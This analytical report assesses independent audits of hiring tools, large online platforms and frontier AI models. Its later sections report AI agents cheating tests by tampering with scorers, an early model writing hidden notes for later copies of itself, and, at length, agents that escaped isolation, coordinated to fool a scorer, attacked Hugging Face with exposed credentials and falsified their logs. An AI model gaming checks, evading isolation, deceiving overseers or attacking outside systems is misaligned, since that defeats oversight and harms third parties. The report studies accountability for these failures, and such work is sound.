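The lack of complaints is unsurprising because applicants often don't know an AI tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Under the law, each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation, and later violations can cost up to $1,500 each, so an employer could in theory owe more than $500,000 for a year. But these penalties are a weak deterrent if the city waits for complaints from people who don't know they have anything to complain about.

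The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement across the department's work in general, but it is not clear how much of the new effort will go to hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. The study could finally produce some evidence about harm, but it will not examine whether audits improve the tools.

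### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a much better record of getting companies to publish audits. Online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. If a company rejects one of the auditor's recommendations, it has to explain why. Many of the duties that auditors check concern AI, such as the recommender systems that choose which videos a user sees next.

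The first 19 services published their reports in late 2024. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* counts 178 obligations that the auditors had to assess. Three big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. Auditors gave a negative opinion on 11% of obligations in the first round and 6% in the second. Fully positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, and the rest were positive with comments. A single failed obligation normally makes the overall opinion negative, so 19 of the 23 services in the second round still failed overall. Services most often failed the obligation to tell users promptly about decisions on content they had reported and how to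 challenge those decisions, with 43% getting a negative opinion on it.

The reported rate of non-compliance had nearly halved by the second round of audits, but this may overstate the audits' effect. Some companies fixed problems, and some auditors used a separate category for faults corrected during the audit period. But the percentages appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, including some of the most serious. The second round also included four new services. The count of obligations is rough too. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, but its auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG applied each opinion to every obligation in that article, so one fault could count several times. KPMG also sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

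The missing conclusions are partly due to policy. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the European Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on protecting children and assessing systemic risks. The auditors argue that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in the law that allows auditors to skip these provisions, and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. The policy protects auditors from being contradicted by the regulator, but it removes their opinion where users most need one.

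Holznagel also criticises how auditors chose their standards. Under its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, EY gave no opinions on legal interpretation, so it mostly copied out the law and used Facebook's own definitions of vague terms. Facebook took "frequently" posting illegal content to mean at least seven violations in a year, and blocked users for 24 hours when they reached that threshold. EY did not publicly say whether that was strict enough. A developer in Illinois will similarly write the framework that its auditor checks. The DSA audits at least made Facebook's definition public, so critics can challenge it.

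The auditors did little testing of the algorithms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The law bans showing ads based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY reached positive conclusions for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. For Facebook and Instagram, it accepted the age that users gave when they signed up, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would not count as a minor. For YouTube, EY reported that the platform distinguished adults from minors with reasonable accuracy, but published neither its method nor an error rate.

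TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it could not get enough evidence about every change to the recommender system during the year, and it gave TikTok a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who acknowledged limits tended to give worse verdicts than those who made claims without supporting figures. KPMG was right not to pass something it couldn't check, but a company comparing auditors might well prefer a less candid one. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, so some of the tests missing from those versions may be in confidential annexes.

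They recommend that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. An auditor could set up accounts for a 15-year-old and a 25-year-old with the same interests and compare the advertisements each account is shown. Tests like this can catch errors that a review of documents would miss. Earlier research they cite found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

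#### What companies did with bad results

X, formerly Twitter, shows how a company can escape a critical audit. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X refused to carry out its recommendations on those duties, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation. It then hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the industry group and gave no opinion on matters under investigation. Albert notes that the law lets companies change auditors, and that some other EU audit rules require it. In KPMG's analysis of the second round, X had no negative opinions on individual obligations. Anyone comparing the two years without knowing about the switch might think X had solved its problems.

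Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after FTI rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors, and FTI gave it the same rating the next year (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub again refused to verify ages across the site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument, but an auditor cannot order a change.

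The Commission can punish companies. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, and it has fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The Commission based these fines on its own findings, and it is hard to tell whether the audits helped. AliExpress's first auditor had given no opinion on whether the company met its main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

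The quality of DSA audits will soon matter for chatbots, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Services designated in 2024 published their first audits in 2025, so ChatGPT's first audit will probably appear in 2027. If the auditor checks only that OpenAI has written a risk assessment, the public will learn very little about how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users.

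### Outside tests of frontier models

Evaluations of the most advanced models provide the clearest cases in which an outsider found a flaw and a developer fixed it. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

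In the same period, the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. It had unusually deep access, including to versions of the models without some safeguards, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said it responded by making engineering changes, enforcing its policies more strictly and further training the filters that catch dangerous requests. Repeated rounds of attack and repair are more useful than one test at the end, because each repair may leave a gap that testers can look for in the next round.

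Also in 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. The model had tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model. It had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and changed the model before launch, so the change cannot be credited to Apollo alone. Still, this is a rare public case in which an assessor advised against a release and the version it had tested did not go on sale.

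In all three cases, most of what the public knows about the fix comes from the developer. An independent retest of the final product, with published results, would be stronger evidence. Developers also have more reason to publicise flaws they fixed than flaws they left in the released product, so the publicised cases may not be representative.

Some evaluations were too short to support a firm conclusion. METR tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025 and said that it might have understated what o3 could do, because it had relatively little time and used only simple agent set-ups. It still found that o3 tried to cheat in 1% to 2% of its attempts at tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that scored them. METR also warned that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage the risks.

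Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of unpublished information for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Agents had escaped from closed environments, given themselves extra permissions, invented results and tried to hide what they had done.

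Two months later, agents at OpenAI, one of those four companies, did most of these things again on a much larger scale. The published list of 44 incidents clearly did not prevent this one, but that does not mean OpenAI ignored the report. Two months is a short time to redesign how a company runs its agents.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited METR to investigate. The account below comes mainly from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026.

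#### Mandate and access

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. METR was to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and was not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

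Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire basic audit of an advanced AI company to cost the same amount.

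The visits were meant to end after two days. By then OpenAI had supplied about 285 records of what individual agents had done and thought, selected by searching for signs of the attack on Hugging Face. To find out how much was missing, METR randomly sampled 100 messages the agents had sent to each other. Fifteen were about the attack, and METR could find the sender's record for only three of them. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied a broader set of records, and METR estimates that the final collection of about 1,300 covers a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

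This was probably the best piece of auditing in the inquiry. Someone else had chosen METR's sample, and METR found an easy way to measure what it left out. OpenAI deserves credit for responding with more data. If METR had accepted the first set, it would have based its conclusions on less than a third of the evidence.

#### What the agents did

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string of text, known as a flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be hacked in the specified way, so many agents had an impossible task and began looking for ways to cheat.

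The agents were meant to be isolated from each other. But on 8 July one of them discovered that it could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and others soon found them. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

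Hundreds of agents then worked to fool the scorer. One assigned jobs to the others, and some gave up their own chances of passing to run risky experiments for the group. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets and ran their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part to help the group.

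Some agents also learned to falsify their records, so the log showed a harmless command while a different one ran. METR found this in about 7% of the records it reviewed, and all the cases it saw were small tests. The agents seemed to be trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. When they attacked Hugging Face, though, they gave malicious files innocent labels. For example, a note described one upload as temporary network diagnostics.

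#### How far to trust the findings

METR's people could not read all 1,300 records, which often ran to millions of words each, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent in the record, and in one case it described a malicious upload without making clear that the upload was deceptive. METR checked what it could, but it cannot rule out further mistakes or even deliberate deception by the model. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound. The conclusion that agents did not seriously try to deceive people is less secure, because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol detecting deception. Having a rival company's model reread a random sample would have been a valuable check, although OpenAI would have had to give that model access to confidential records.

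OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the inquiry. It limited METR to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from any removals noted in the report.

METR also admits it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for the admission, which shows that an assessor who takes no fee can still worry about being invited back. One reader, commenting on the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for the kind of access that American air crash investigators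 have, by law if necessary.

#### What followed

In its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work informed its analysis. OpenAI had also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings. OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its mandate did not include checking the new monitoring. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November may show whether the changes work, if OpenAI lets the assessors publish their findings.

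The inquiry therefore gave the public a more detailed account of an accident than it usually gets. It did not establish who at OpenAI should have prevented the attack, and METR had no mandate to investigate that question.

### Harm that nobody has counted

The table sorts these cases by what happened after the check.

| Case | Flaw found | Flaw fixed | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's bias audits | Rarely in public; nearly all posted ratios were above 0.8 | No public evidence | The city found one problem at 32 companies; state auditors found 17 |
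| DSA audits | Yes, on 6% of obligations in the second round | Some faults, during the audit; X and Pornhub rejected major findings | The Commission has fined companies, but on its own findings |
| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent | Two security flaws | Yes, within a business day, according to OpenAI | No known penalty |
| UK tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses | Some, according to OpenAI | No known penalty |
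| Apollo's test of Claude Opus 4 | Frequent deception in an early version | Anthropic changed the model before launch | Anthropic did not sell the version Apollo tested |
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry | A detailed account of the attack | OpenAI reports better monitoring; METR did not check it | Outside the mandate |

The table has no column for harm because none of these checks measured it. No published study appears to compare the harm done by AI systems that passed an independent assessment with the harm done by similar systems that were not assessed. Criminals could have exploited the ChatGPT Agent flaws, so fixing them very likely protected some users, but nobody knows how many.

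Such a study would be difficult, even with good records. In the earlier example, a chatbot that exactly met its limit caused a serious injury about once every five years. At that rate, 100 unverified chatbots would cause about 20 serious injuries in a year. If verification halved the rate, 100 verified chatbots would cause about 10. But even if verification did nothing, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about one study in ten. Researchers would need to include more chatbots, follow them for more years or count a more common kind of harm.

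Existing laws offer some natural comparisons. Researchers could compare how the gap between men's and women's chances of getting an interview changed after July 2023 in New York City and in nearby cities, though so few employers posted audits that any effect might be too small to see. They could also compare online platforms just above the DSA's threshold of 45 million users with those just below it. The larger platforms have other duties besides audits, so this comparison would not isolate the effect of auditing, but it could show whether the duties together make users safer.
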